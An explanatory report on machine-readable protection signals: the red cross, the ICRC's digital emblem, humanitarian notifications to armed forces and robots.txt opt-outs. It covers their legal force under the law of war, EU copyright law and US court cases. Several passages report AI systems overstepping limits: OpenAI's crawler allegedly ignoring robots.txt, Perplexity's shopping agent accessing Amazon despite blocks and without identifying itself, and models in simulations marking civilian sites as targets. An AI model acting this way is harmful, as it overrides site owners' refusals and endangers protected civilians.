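# Machine-readable protection signals and whether AI systems respect them

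## What protection signals are and what they can do

A protection signal is a mark, message or file that a third party uses to tell automated systems, or the people who run them, to spare something or leave it alone. Hospitals, aid agencies and publishers use them, and a hospital in a war zone may have reason to use several at once.

Suppose the managers of a hospital in a war zone send its coordinates to the armies on both sides, so that military planners can add it to their no-strike lists of objects they must not attack. The managers also have a red cross painted on the roof. A photograph in Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) shows a worker doing this at a hospital in Srinagar in 2019, as tension rose between India and Pakistan. They mark the servers that hold patient records with a digital emblem, a machine-readable sign that the law of war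 protects those computers. They also put a text file called robots.txt on the hospital's public website, asking AI companies not to collect its pages.

The coordinates belong to one family of signals, humanitarian notifications. Gillard (2024), writing for the think tank Chatham House, describes notification as a voluntary system through which humanitarian organisations give the warring parties structured information about their own facilities and movements. The military term is deconfliction, which first meant keeping an army from firing on its own side, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The red cross and its planned digital form belong to a second family, emblems, whose meaning comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Robots.txt belongs to a third family, along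 with newer ways of refusing AI use of web content.

Three of the hospital's four measures are possible today. The other, the digital emblem, is still a prototype. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) presented it in Geneva on 9 July 2026 and expects to test it for several more years. Cyberspace does not yet have a widely adopted equivalent of the red cross, as Microsoft acknowledges in *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*.

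*Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) names the roles that people and organisations play around an emblem. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. With small changes, its terms fit the other signals too. The *issuer*, here the hospital, puts out a signal for something it controls. An *authority*, usually a state, entitles the issuer to use a protective sign. The *validator* is the person or program, such as a targeting officer or a military hacker's scanning tool, that looks for a signal and checks whether it is genuine.

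Of the hospital's signals, only the emblems require official permission; it can send out its coordinates or publish a robots.txt file without any. In many countries the defence ministry decides who may display the red cross in wartime, and the Practical Guide links this rule to the absence of emblems on medical facilities in opposition-held parts of Syria after 2011.

On the web, software usually reads the signal. A *crawler* fetches many pages automatically, for a search index or a training corpus. A *user-triggered fetcher* fetches a page because someone has just asked an AI assistant a question or given it a task. An *AI agent* is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out the steps of a task, such as opening web pages or running commands. The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), the original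 robots.txt document, defines robots as programs that retrieve linked pages recursively, which leaves out a fetcher that opens one page and stops. An agent that spends an hour following links is harder to place. A later and stricter specification, also titled *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, counts a program as a robot even if it picks its pages by some heuristic and spreads its requests over a long time, which fairly describes such an agent.

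### Signals and barriers

A signal gives people information but leaves them free to go ahead, whereas a barrier, such as a blast wall, a firewall or a password, stops them. All four of the hospital's measures are signals, and the people who design such measures say so. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the formal robots.txt standard of 2022, that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they advise site owners who want to control access to use a security measure such as a login. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026) write for the ICRC in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that the digital emblem is not a cybersecurity tool, "just as the physical emblems are not shields". Rodenhäuser and Vignati add that a hospital that adopts the emblem will still need its own cyber defences, much as a hospital in a war zone takes physical measures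 against stray fire.

A signal's usefulness depends on who receives it. Rodenhäuser and Vignati expect the digital emblem mainly to reduce harm from law-abiding operators, with some possible deterrent effect on malicious ones. Stéphane Duguin, who heads the Geneva foundation Protect.ngo, told Swissinfo that the threats to humanitarian organisations come from criminals who extort ransoms indiscriminately and from states that oppose an organisation's work. Neither group seems likely to heed a legal sign, although Duguin calls the emblem a good solution for reducing the risk of targeted attacks in conflict.

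Hospitals use signals anyway, partly because barriers are often unavailable or impractical. No hospital can armour its roof against a large bomb, and putting its website behind a login would shut out patients along with crawlers. Some of the harm also comes from people who would have held back had they known what they were about to hit, and this is the harm a signal can prevent.

People with bad intentions can read protection signals too. Anyone can open a robots.txt file, so a site owner who lists a private folder there reveals that it exists. Fainchtein and colleagues warn that displaying an emblem may in some cases make an attack more likely, and they want issuers to be able to remove a digital emblem when the risk outweighs the benefit. Rodenhäuser and Vignati think the added exposure to skilled attackers may be small, because they can already identify a hospital's network, and that less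 sophisticated attackers might gain more from the marking but can do less damage. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, is more confident. He told Swissinfo that in 1864 some might have feared that marked ambulances would draw more fire, and that "the opposite proved true". He offered no figures, and the experience of battlefield ambulances is weak evidence of what will happen to servers.

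A signal can be useful even after it fails to prevent an attack. Fainchtein and colleagues discuss "proof of presence", a record showing that an emblem could be found and verified at the time of an alleged violation. Such a record would make it harder for an attacker to plead ignorance.

### What has to go right

A protective sign painted on a roof can prevent a bombing only if the receiver finds it, understands it, believes it, connects it with the right object, and acts on it. Each of these five steps can fail in ordinary ways.

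Crawlers look for robots.txt only at the top level of the site. If the hospital's web manager saves the file in a subfolder by mistake, the server will normally return a "not found" error, and under the standard the crawler may then fetch everything. Digital emblems will have gaps too. The charter of the IETF working group on the subject, *Digital Emblems (diem)*, limits the group's first efforts to emblems that identify their bearer by a full domain name, and some of a hospital's systems may not have one.

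*Understanding* fails when the receiver sees the mark but does not know what it means. Fainchtein and colleagues report that most medical aid organisations use their own logos instead of the red cross, even where they could get permission to use the cross. Soldiers owe a hospital with such a logo the same protection if they can reasonably understand the logo as a medical one, but a soldier who has never seen it may not. Military computer systems have a similar problem with coordinates. CNA's *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* describes current notification processes as ad hoc, and recommends a common system partly because militaries would find more consistent information easier to integrate.

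Protection signals also depend on *belief*. In Syria and Yemen, OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, compiled very large lists of coordinates from aid organisations and local authorities and passed them to the warring parties. According to the Practical Guide, OCHA did not check what stood at those places. An officer who finds one wrong entry has some reason to doubt the rest. The ICRC and MSF try to avoid this by dealing with the parties directly and sending only the coordinates of sites they run. Emblems and official markings can also be deliberately abused. Smugglers, for example, have used diplomatic markings as cover for drugs, which gives customs officers a reason to distrust honest couriers.

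A believable signal may still point to the wrong object. If a clinic moves and nobody updates its coordinates, the old building stays on the list and the new one is missing. Military records also go out of date. On 28 February 2026, a US strike killed scores of children at a primary school in Minab, Iran. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing a New York Times report on the military's own investigation, writes that officers had derived the target coordinates from outdated data and that the school building had formerly been part of the naval base under attack. The outdated data came from military records, not a humanitarian notification, but lists of protected sites also need to be kept current.

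Finally, the receiver has to act on the signal. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify it. Notifications also depend on the receiver's decisions earlier in the process. In Yemen, a permanent site went onto the no-strike list only after the Saudi-led coalition had accepted it, according to The Global Observatory's *Improving “Notification” Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work* (2019).

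A signal works only if all five steps succeed, so small weaknesses compound. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole signal would work only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). In practice, the steps are not independent. Fainchtein and colleagues argue that armed forces will pay attention to digital emblems only if they are confident that their targets cannot fake them, so doubts about authenticity will also reduce the number of people who look for an emblem. An issuer can do a lot to make its signal visible, legible, verifiable and current, but it has much less influence over what the receiver does next.

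### Legal status, facts and wishes

The hospital's signals also differ in what they convey. The hospital uses the red cross, on the roof or on a server, to claim protected legal status under IHL. It gives its coordinates to report a fact, which is where it is. It uses robots.txt to state a wish about what other people's software should do.

A validator has to test each of these differently. For a claim of status, it must check whether the issuer is entitled to make the claim, which can change even when the marking painted on the roof does not. Under the 1864 *Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded in Armies*, military hospitals were protected only "as long as they accommodate wounded and sick", and under present law a hospital may lose its protection if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy. The claim of status would then be false, though the coordinates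 would still be accurate.

A report of fact has to be accurate when someone relies on it. Under OCHA's guide for aid organisations in Iraq, each sender is responsible for the accuracy of what it submits.

A robots.txt file expresses the wishes of the server's administrator, which may differ from those of the people who write the pages. The 1994 robots.txt document lists as a drawback that only the administrator can maintain the file, not the people who look after individual documents. A doctor who writes a page of medical advice for a hospital's website may want it included in an AI model's training data, but she has no say in the file unless the administrator gives her one.

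The three kinds of content differ most in what a missing signal means. The Practical Guide describes the emblem as a visible sign of protected status, not a precondition for it, so a hospital without a red cross is still protected. Notification works the same way. OCHA's *Civil-Military Coordination & Humanitarian Notification System (HNS)*, a page for aid organisations in Ukraine, states that the duty not to attack civilians applies with or without a notification system. The Practical Guide warns that armies may come to treat notification as clearance, which would disadvantage all the civilians who have no way of getting onto a list. Under the robots.txt standard, by contrast, crawlers may fetch anything if the file is missing. It would be a grave error for targeting software to treat a missing signal as permission in the same way.

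### From the red cross to AI agents

The 1864 convention gave hospitals and ambulances a uniform flag, and their staff an armlet, each with a red cross on a white background. D'Cunha and Vignati explain that the design was simple partly so that people could reproduce it quickly with whatever materials they had in wartime. By the 1970s the ICRC had concluded that a visual sign was no longer enough, partly because nobody can see a cross on an aircraft's fuselage at night. In 1977 states adopted rules for light and radio signals, including a flashing blue light for medical aircraft.

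Robots.txt was a response to web robots that, in 1993 and 1994, swamped servers with rapid requests or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting votes. Robot developers agreed on a shared convention on 30 June 1994, with nobody to enforce it. Koster (1994) announced it three days later in *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* and wrote that most robots then in operation either used it already or would soon. The ICRC began to study a digital emblem in 2020 and chose a design named the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

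For most of this history, a person either read the sign or wrote the fixed rule that made a program obey it. AI agents can now interpret a sign during a task and decide how to respond, and armed forces now use AI models in their work. Democracy Now!'s *Study Shows Advanced AI Models Flagged Civilian Infrastructure as Military Targets* (2026) reports that in simulations by the evaluation company Vals AI, advanced models repeatedly marked civilians and civilian sites as targets, and that Anthropic's models did worst overall. It also reports that the Pentagon has boasted about how much it relies on such models in the war against Iran.

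## Which signals an AI system is bound to respect

Protection signals bind states, companies and people, not AI systems themselves. In war, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, IHL covers every use of AI in fighting, and "humans – not machines – remain legally responsible" for decisions to use force. A US appeals court took much the same view of an AI shopping assistant in August 2026. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as calling it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Anyone who builds or runs such a system therefore needs to know who must heed a signal on its behalf, and what consequences they would face for a breach.

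### Hospitals in the law of war

Hospitals are protected because they care for the wounded and sick, so armies owe them the same protection whether or not they are marked. The ICRC's *Protection of Medical Personnel, Units and Transports During Armed Conflict* separates two duties. The duty to *respect* medical facilities forbids attacking them or unduly interfering with their work, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Military hackers would breach it by encrypting patient records or even slowing down a hospital's systems. The duty to *protect* requires positive steps. A warring party that learns of a serious cyber threat to a hospital, and has the power to deal with it, must do what it feasibly can. Both duties bind states and armed groups, in civil wars as well as wars between states. They also bind individual members of hacker groups.

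Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as hospitals have. If they later discover a mistake, they must cancel or suspend the attack. If CNN's sources are right that officials ignored alerts before the Minab school strike, re-checking the target seems to have been feasible.

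Article 57 does not mention humanitarian notifications, which remain voluntary. Ignoring an aid agency's email does not by itself break the law. But checking a target against coordinates already on file takes little effort, and an officer who attacks without doing so will struggle to argue that the check was not feasible.

If the checks leave doubt, Article 50 of the protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for buildings normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as schools, houses and places of worship. The United States has never ratified the protocol, and its military long disputed that customary law contained any such presumption. In 2023, however, the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military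 objectives.

This presumption matters for targeting software because the attacker has to establish that a building is a military objective, and a result of "no emblem found" gives an operator almost no information about that. A model that scores buildings from 0 to 1 also needs a threshold, and neither article supplies one. Whoever sets the threshold is making a legal judgement for the commander, perhaps without realising it.

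A hospital can lose its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. The ICRC gives the example of launching offensive cyber operations from a hospital's computers. The enemy must also first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the hospital must fail to heed it. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, having armed guards does not count as a harmful act, nor does keeping small arms taken from wounded patients. Even after a hospital loses its protection, the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and take precautions.

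An aerial camera can pick out a red cross, but it can show few of the facts that determine whether a hospital has lost its protection. A commander also has to know whether anyone gave a warning and how long the hospital had to respond. A program that always spares marked buildings will therefore sometimes be more cautious than the law requires.

Intentionally directing an attack against a medical unit is a war crime. An officer who mistook a hospital for a barracks has not committed that crime, though the officer's state may still have breached its duty to verify the target and may owe reparations. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, lists attacks on hospitals separately from attacks on buildings and people displaying the emblems, so prosecutors can bring a case even if the hospital displayed no emblem.

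The company that supplied the targeting model faces a different risk, which is that its infrastructure could become a lawful target. According to the ICRC, technology companies and their staff are civilian by default, but a company's infrastructure can lose its protection if an army's use of it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

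### Perfidy and misuse of the emblem

IHL also restricts false signals. Article 37 of the protocol defines *perfidy* as inviting an enemy to believe that the law requires them to spare you, with the intention of betraying that trust. The article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way, for example by shooting them from a marked ambulance. Camouflage and decoys are lawful because they mislead the enemy without falsely signalling legal protection.

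The ban on misusing the emblem is broader because it applies even when no one is harmed. For example, an army that moves ammunition under a red cross violates Article 38. The First Geneva Convention also requires states to prevent and punish misuse at all times, so national laws apply in peacetime, including to businesses that put a red cross on their products. Soldiers who use the emblem perfidiously and cause death or serious injury commit a grave breach of the protocol, and states must prosecute the suspects or hand them over.

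Article 38 covers signs that the treaties provide for, and the digital emblem is not yet one of them. The ban on perfidy concerns false claims to protection in any form, so it could in principle apply to the false use of a digital emblem before states have agreed on one.

### The European opt-out

On the web, European Union copyright law gives a refusal the most legal force. Copying an article into a training set is a reproduction, which normally requires permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive waives that requirement for text and data mining (the automated analysis of text and data) if the developer has lawful access to the work. The waiver does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means", a phrase that the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*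 (2026) takes from Article 4(3). A developer who then copies the work without permission infringes copyright.

The right to make this reservation belongs to the rightsholder, who may have no way to exercise it. AEPO-ARTIS, a performers' organisation, objects that the protocols under discussion are useless to performers and authors who don't control the website or file in which their work appears.

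Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act also requires any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and obeying reservations. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 and can fine a developer whose policy falls short up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Publishers can separately sue over the copying itself.

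A voluntary code of practice is more specific. Signatories commit to use crawlers that respect robots.txt, along with any later version that the IETF shows to be workable. They also commit to follow other suitable protocols that standards bodies adopt or an EU process identifies. Companies that have not signed must still meet the duty in Article 53. Both the article and the code deal with collecting material for models, and it is much less clear whether they cover a user-triggered fetcher that opens one page to answer one question.

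The Commission has been trying to draw up a list of those other protocols. The CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* describes a plan to consult, hold workshops, publish an agreed list and review it at least every two years. The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026. According to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, which gives the technology industry's view, participants disagreed and the Commission delayed the second workshop.

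The article finds none of the seven candidate protocols fit for purpose and criticizes the Commission for leaving technology trade associations out of the workshops. AI developers have an interest in a short list, but some of the objections are practical. For example, web platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress images, so an opt-out stored there can disappear. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, nevertheless wants photo metadata to count as an opt-out, because photos have carried rights information in metadata for more than 20 years.

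The Commission has also paid for a study of a central registry, which would recognise a work from a digital fingerprint of its content even after someone renamed or reformatted the file. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that the study found existing opt-outs "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented" and often ineffective. The registry would not determine who owns a work, so it could record an opt-out from someone with no right to make one. The UK government considered its own opt-out system but has shelved it, partly because creators said they could not opt out on every platform and for every copy.

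### What counts as machine-readable

The most useful ruling on this point so far comes from Hamburg. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION, a German non-profit, for using one of his pictures to create a dataset for AI training. A photo agency had published the picture on a website whose terms of use, written in ordinary prose, barred automated programs. In 2024 the regional court leaned towards accepting that prose as a valid reservation, but it decided the case for LAION under the separate exception for scientific research.

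On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION, but it rejected the opt-out. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the judges did not consider an opt-out in natural language machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION used the picture. LAION could therefore rely on the general exception in Article 4 as well as the research exception, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. The ruling is not final. Freshfields notes that the court allowed a further appeal, and an undated case tracker, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, lists the case as pending at the German Federal Court of Justice.

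Open Future's *LAION Round 2* identifies the appeal court's main criterion as "automated actionability", meaning that software must be able to detect a reservation and act on it. Open Future argues that this requires a common vocabulary, so that a refusal means the same thing in every protocol. The IETF is working on one.

The reference to 2021 could matter because an ordinary crawler of that time could not interpret a page of legal terms, whereas a language model in 2026 can. Reading every website's terms would still take far more computation than parsing a short file. If the Federal Court of Justice also judges machine-readability by the technology of the time, refusals in plain language may be valid against newer systems, even though Kneschke's failed against LAION.

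The EU's Court of Justice may not resolve this soon. The Commission expected it to interpret Article 4 in *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher is suing over Google's Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, proposed that it decline to answer the questions about training. He considered them hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He added, for completeness, that the mining exception generally permits training, but *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

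Advocate General Szpunar wants the court to concentrate on chatbots that retrieve articles to answer users' questions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release in Spanish, sets out two factors for deciding whether this infringes a press publisher's right of reproduction. The first is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, in particular by bypassing an effective technical measure such as a paywall. The second is whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

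### Refusals in American courts

The United States has no equivalent of Article 4(3), so companies whose refusals are ignored have sued under statutes written for other purposes. Ziff Davis, a digital media publisher, used robots.txt to tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay off its websites, and alleges that OpenAI scraped them anyway. Part of its lawsuit relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

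Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Courthouse News quotes him comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler can ignore robots.txt and fetch the page without a password or decryption key, so Stein found nothing that OpenAI had circumvented. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reproduces a passage in which Stein calls the file's directives "merely requests".

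Ziff Davis also asked to add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt, but Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused in a separate December order. The publisher can still argue that the copying itself infringed its copyright, and it would normally have to wait for a final judgment before appealing the dismissal. The dismissal does not bind other judges because it is a trial court decision.

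*Amazon v. Perplexity* is about an agent acting for a customer. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for users, including inside their password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that Amazon also accused the assistant of failing to identify itself as an AI agent.

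On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. She thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the assistant works, which the appeal judges examined closely. The browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do on the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They were also reluctant to interpret a criminal statute so broadly that ordinary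 shoppers might face prosecution for using an agent.

This reasoning depends on where the software runs, so two agents that make the same purchases despite the same refusal could expose their developers to quite different legal risks. If an agent opened Amazon's pages from its developer's own servers, the developer would be in direct contact with Amazon and could not rely on the same argument. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, therefore advises developers to avoid such connections.

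On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona, writing for FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, so the August ruling stands. That ruling sent the lawsuit back to the district court, where it continues. The judges limited their holding to "access" under the two hacking laws and left open other claims, including tort. In a footnote, they added that Amazon may still regulate its own users through its terms of service, so shoppers may be the ones who have to respect Amazon's refusal.

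### A request or a rule

These cases leave open whether a site's refusal *should* have legal force. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion, thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents entering their systems.

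Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, sees merit in both positions. Amazon had made its wishes clear, and server operators need some legal power against hostile attacks. But if sites could create enforceable barriers just by writing them into their terms, people might have to check that they had permission to visit each site, and could incur serious liability by accident. Goldman also expects operators to claim more than the law gives them.

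Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, is more concerned about publishers. He asks whether the weaker side in such a relationship can effectively refuse, and objects that Szpunar's opinion assumes publishers can bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. A legal right to refuse is worth less to a publisher that depends on the readers a search company sends it. The European Parliament also called the existing EU framework insufficient for the problems of licensing material to AI developers, in a resolution of 10 March 2026.

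Stein's comparison with a lawn supports a narrower conclusion than "merely requests" might suggest. A sign does not stop anyone from walking on the grass, but it tells them they lack permission, which can matter in a later dispute. EU law uses a reservation in this way, as notice that the developer must ask first. The American claims relied on laws against breaking in, so the rulings do not settle how much legal weight a refusal carries as notice in a contract or trespass dispute.

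The European approach seems reasonable for training crawlers, whose operators can easily check a standard file before they copy anything. It would be harder to justify applying it to someone who asks an assistant to buy a kettle and has never heard of robots.txt.

In early December 2026 the main rules were as follows.

| Signal | Who must heed it | Rule | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, marked or unmarked | States, armed groups and their members | IHL duties to respect, protect and verify | State responsibility; war crime if the attack was intentional |
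| Notified coordinates | The same parties, when verifying targets | No separate duty to accept notifications | Evidence of what the attacker knew |
| Red cross emblem | Anyone who displays it | Bans on perfidy and misuse | Prosecution under national or international law |
| Digital emblem | Nobody yet, but the hospital's own protection applies | No treaty provides for it so far | As for any hospital |
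| Machine-readable opt-out, EU | Developers mining protected works, except for scientific research | Copyright directive, Article 4(3); AI Act, Article 53(1)(c) | Copyright claim; AI Office fine |
| Robots.txt, US | Nobody because of the file alone, in *Ziff Davis* | Section 1201 does not cover it | Copyright claim over the copying |
| Refusal of a shopping agent, US | Perhaps the user, through the site's terms | No CFAA "access" by the developer on the facts of *Amazon* | Contract and tort claims remain open |

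## Notifying armed forces of hospitals, aid sites and convoys

Armies have no separate duty to accept humanitarian notifications, and an aid group's coordinates help only if they reach whoever chooses the targets. *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction* (Bebbington, Fang-Horvath and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which aid organisations *notify* armed forces, which then *deconflict* by taking the information into account when they plan operations. The paper reports at least 13 notification systems in 11 crises since 2011.

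### One notification from start to finish

World Central Kitchen (WCK), an American food charity, planned to collect a shipment of food from a jetty in Gaza on 1 April 2024 and take it to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah. In the days before, its staff sent the plan to the Coordination and Liaison Administration (CLA), which handles aid activities in Gaza and is part of COGAT, a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. They used an agreed template, which had fields for the organisation, task, vehicles, planned route and people travelling, with photographs.

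Australia, which lost a citizen that night, sent Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response. His findings, published in the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), document what happened to the plan next in unusual detail.

CLA staff translated the plan and passed the approved details to Southern Command, the Israeli army's headquarters for the area. The operations order for the delivery dealt mainly with the jetty. Southern Command put the movements of the trucks and escort vehicles in an annex, which it sent separately some hours later. The annex should have gone to the brigade whose attack cell directed drone strikes, and its contents to the drone operator. Israeli investigators found that the details never got that far, though Binskin leaves open the possibility that someone received the annex and did not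 read it all.

That evening a locally hired guard on one of the aid trucks fired into the air. The notification had not mentioned armed guards, and brigade officers watching by drone concluded that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. They asked the CLA about the gunmen. The CLA tried to reach the convoy, then WCK's international contacts, then WCK's American headquarters. The headquarters eventually got a WhatsApp message from a colleague in Gaza saying that the guards carried "fake guns". The exchange seems to have continued after the attack began. Between 23:09 and 23:13, missiles hit three WCK vehicles one after another and killed seven people.

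Israel's official explanation was mistaken identity. According to the army's investigators, a drone operator thought a WCK driver had put a gun into one of the vehicles, and the operators could not see the WCK logos on the roofs in the dark. Higher command had already refused one request to strike, and the division's commander had ruled out further strikes around aid convoys that night. Brigade staff decided the restriction no longer applied once the vehicles had left the warehouse. They then attacked the second and third vehicles without identifying them again, which broke the army's rules. The army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three.

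Binskin judged that the army had not knowingly attacked aid workers. He watched the unedited drone footage, but without sound, and he could not compel evidence. The account of what the brigade's officers believed therefore comes largely from the army's own inquiry. WCK called for an independent investigation.

### Notifications and no-strike lists

Just Security's *Humanitarian Notification in Gaza is Broken* (2024) explains that officers may use notifications from aid groups to update their armed force's no-strike list, but that the two are separate. According to CNA, intelligence analysts generally compile the list, which includes schools, dams and religious sites as well as hospitals and aid organisations. Militaries also keep a *restricted target list* of lawful targets that they may attack only with special care, such as an arms store close to a hospital.

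Before an attack, officers should compare the target with both lists. If it appears on the no-strike list, someone may have mistaken a hospital for a military target, and the check gives officers a chance to catch the error. If they still think the site has become a military target, CNA recommends that they give the required warning and formally take it off the list before attacking.

A headquarters can have an accurate list of protected sites that never reaches the people firing. In October 2015, a US gunship attacked an MSF hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people by Just Security's count. Higher headquarters knew the building was a hospital, but the aircrew did not find out in time. US Central Command later ordered personnel to load the list of verified no-strike sites onto aircraft in advance and to use it when making targeting decisions.

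A targeting program could make this comparison automatically by measuring the distance from a proposed target to every site on the list, but someone would still have to choose the distance that triggers an alert. The New York Times' *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria* describes a clinic whose listed position was 240 metres off. A limit of 100 metres would miss that clinic, while a limit of a kilometre would catch it but flag so many targets in a dense city that operators might start dismissing the alerts. CNA also suggests showing protected sites on the screens that commanders and pilots already use to track friendly and enemy forces.

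### What to send, to whom and how often

It is easier to notify an army of a building than of a convoy. A static no-strike list can include a warehouse because it stays in place, but the list leaves out movements, so an army needs another way to send a convoy's route and timing to the units along the road. Those details can go out of date within minutes. WCK said that its vehicles had followed the agreed route. Israeli investigators later concluded that they had not, but nobody in the army had noticed that night, so the change played no part in the attack.

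An aid group can send its information to the warring parties through OCHA or directly. Gillard, writing for Chatham House, explains that the ICRC and MSF do not want an intermediary when they seek security guarantees. For MSF, sending coordinates is the last step in a negotiation about where and how it will work. MSF informs every party to the conflict, including armed groups. OCHA has mainly notified states, because until recently only states carried out significant air operations.

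A direct line to the military is useful only if it reaches the right person. During the Kunduz attack, MSF staff rang several numbers that the US military had given them, but they were for the wrong contacts, and the attack went on far longer than it should have. In Gaza, aid groups cannot speak directly to field commanders and have to go through COGAT, which one aid official described to the International Crisis Group as "a switchboard without an operator".

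A small error in coordinates can identify the wrong building. A thousandth of a degree of latitude is about 111 metres, so a sender needs at least four decimal places to pick out one building. The New York Times found that the listed coordinates of one bombed Syrian hospital pointed to an unrelated structure about 765 metres to the north, an error of less than 0.007 degrees. Photographs can help an analyst catch such mistakes. Anera, an American aid group, sent the Israeli military pictures of its staff's homes along with the coordinates.

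Aid groups also have to decide how often to update their entries. In Yemen, MSF had sent the coordinates of one facility every week for over two months before the Saudi-led coalition bombed it in June 2018, according to The Global Observatory. Removing an entry can be harder than adding one. If fighters take over a warehouse to store weapons, the aid group may want to withdraw its notification, but doing so would reveal to the other side that something had changed there. As a partial solution, Gillard describes cleaning up the whole list at regular intervals without giving reasons for individual removals.

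Long lists are also a problem. The list for Yemen grew to more than 28,000 objects, including cement factories, and had temporary entries for restaurants and hotels that UN staff visited. Gillard doubts that any armed force can meaningfully process tens of thousands of entries on top of its own. She would limit notification to humanitarian premises and others that aid groups directly control. But officials are reluctant to shorten a list because they fear blame if a site they removed is later attacked. Some armies also resist shortening lists because they cite the number of notified sites as proof that they choose targets carefully.

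### A prototype with standard formats

In 2020 the US Agency for International Development began a project with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to build a better notification system. CNA, which advised on the project, describes a prototype in which each aid organisation updates its own entries, chooses which parties receive them and can ask for confirmation of receipt. The system stores the messages on a blockchain, a shared record designed so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. This means an army could not plausibly deny that an aid group had sent a particular message.

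Aid groups use incompatible systems, and militaries receive reports that are duplicated, inaccurate or late. With a standard format, software could reject incomplete reports, merge duplicates and load a site onto a military map without anyone retyping its coordinates.

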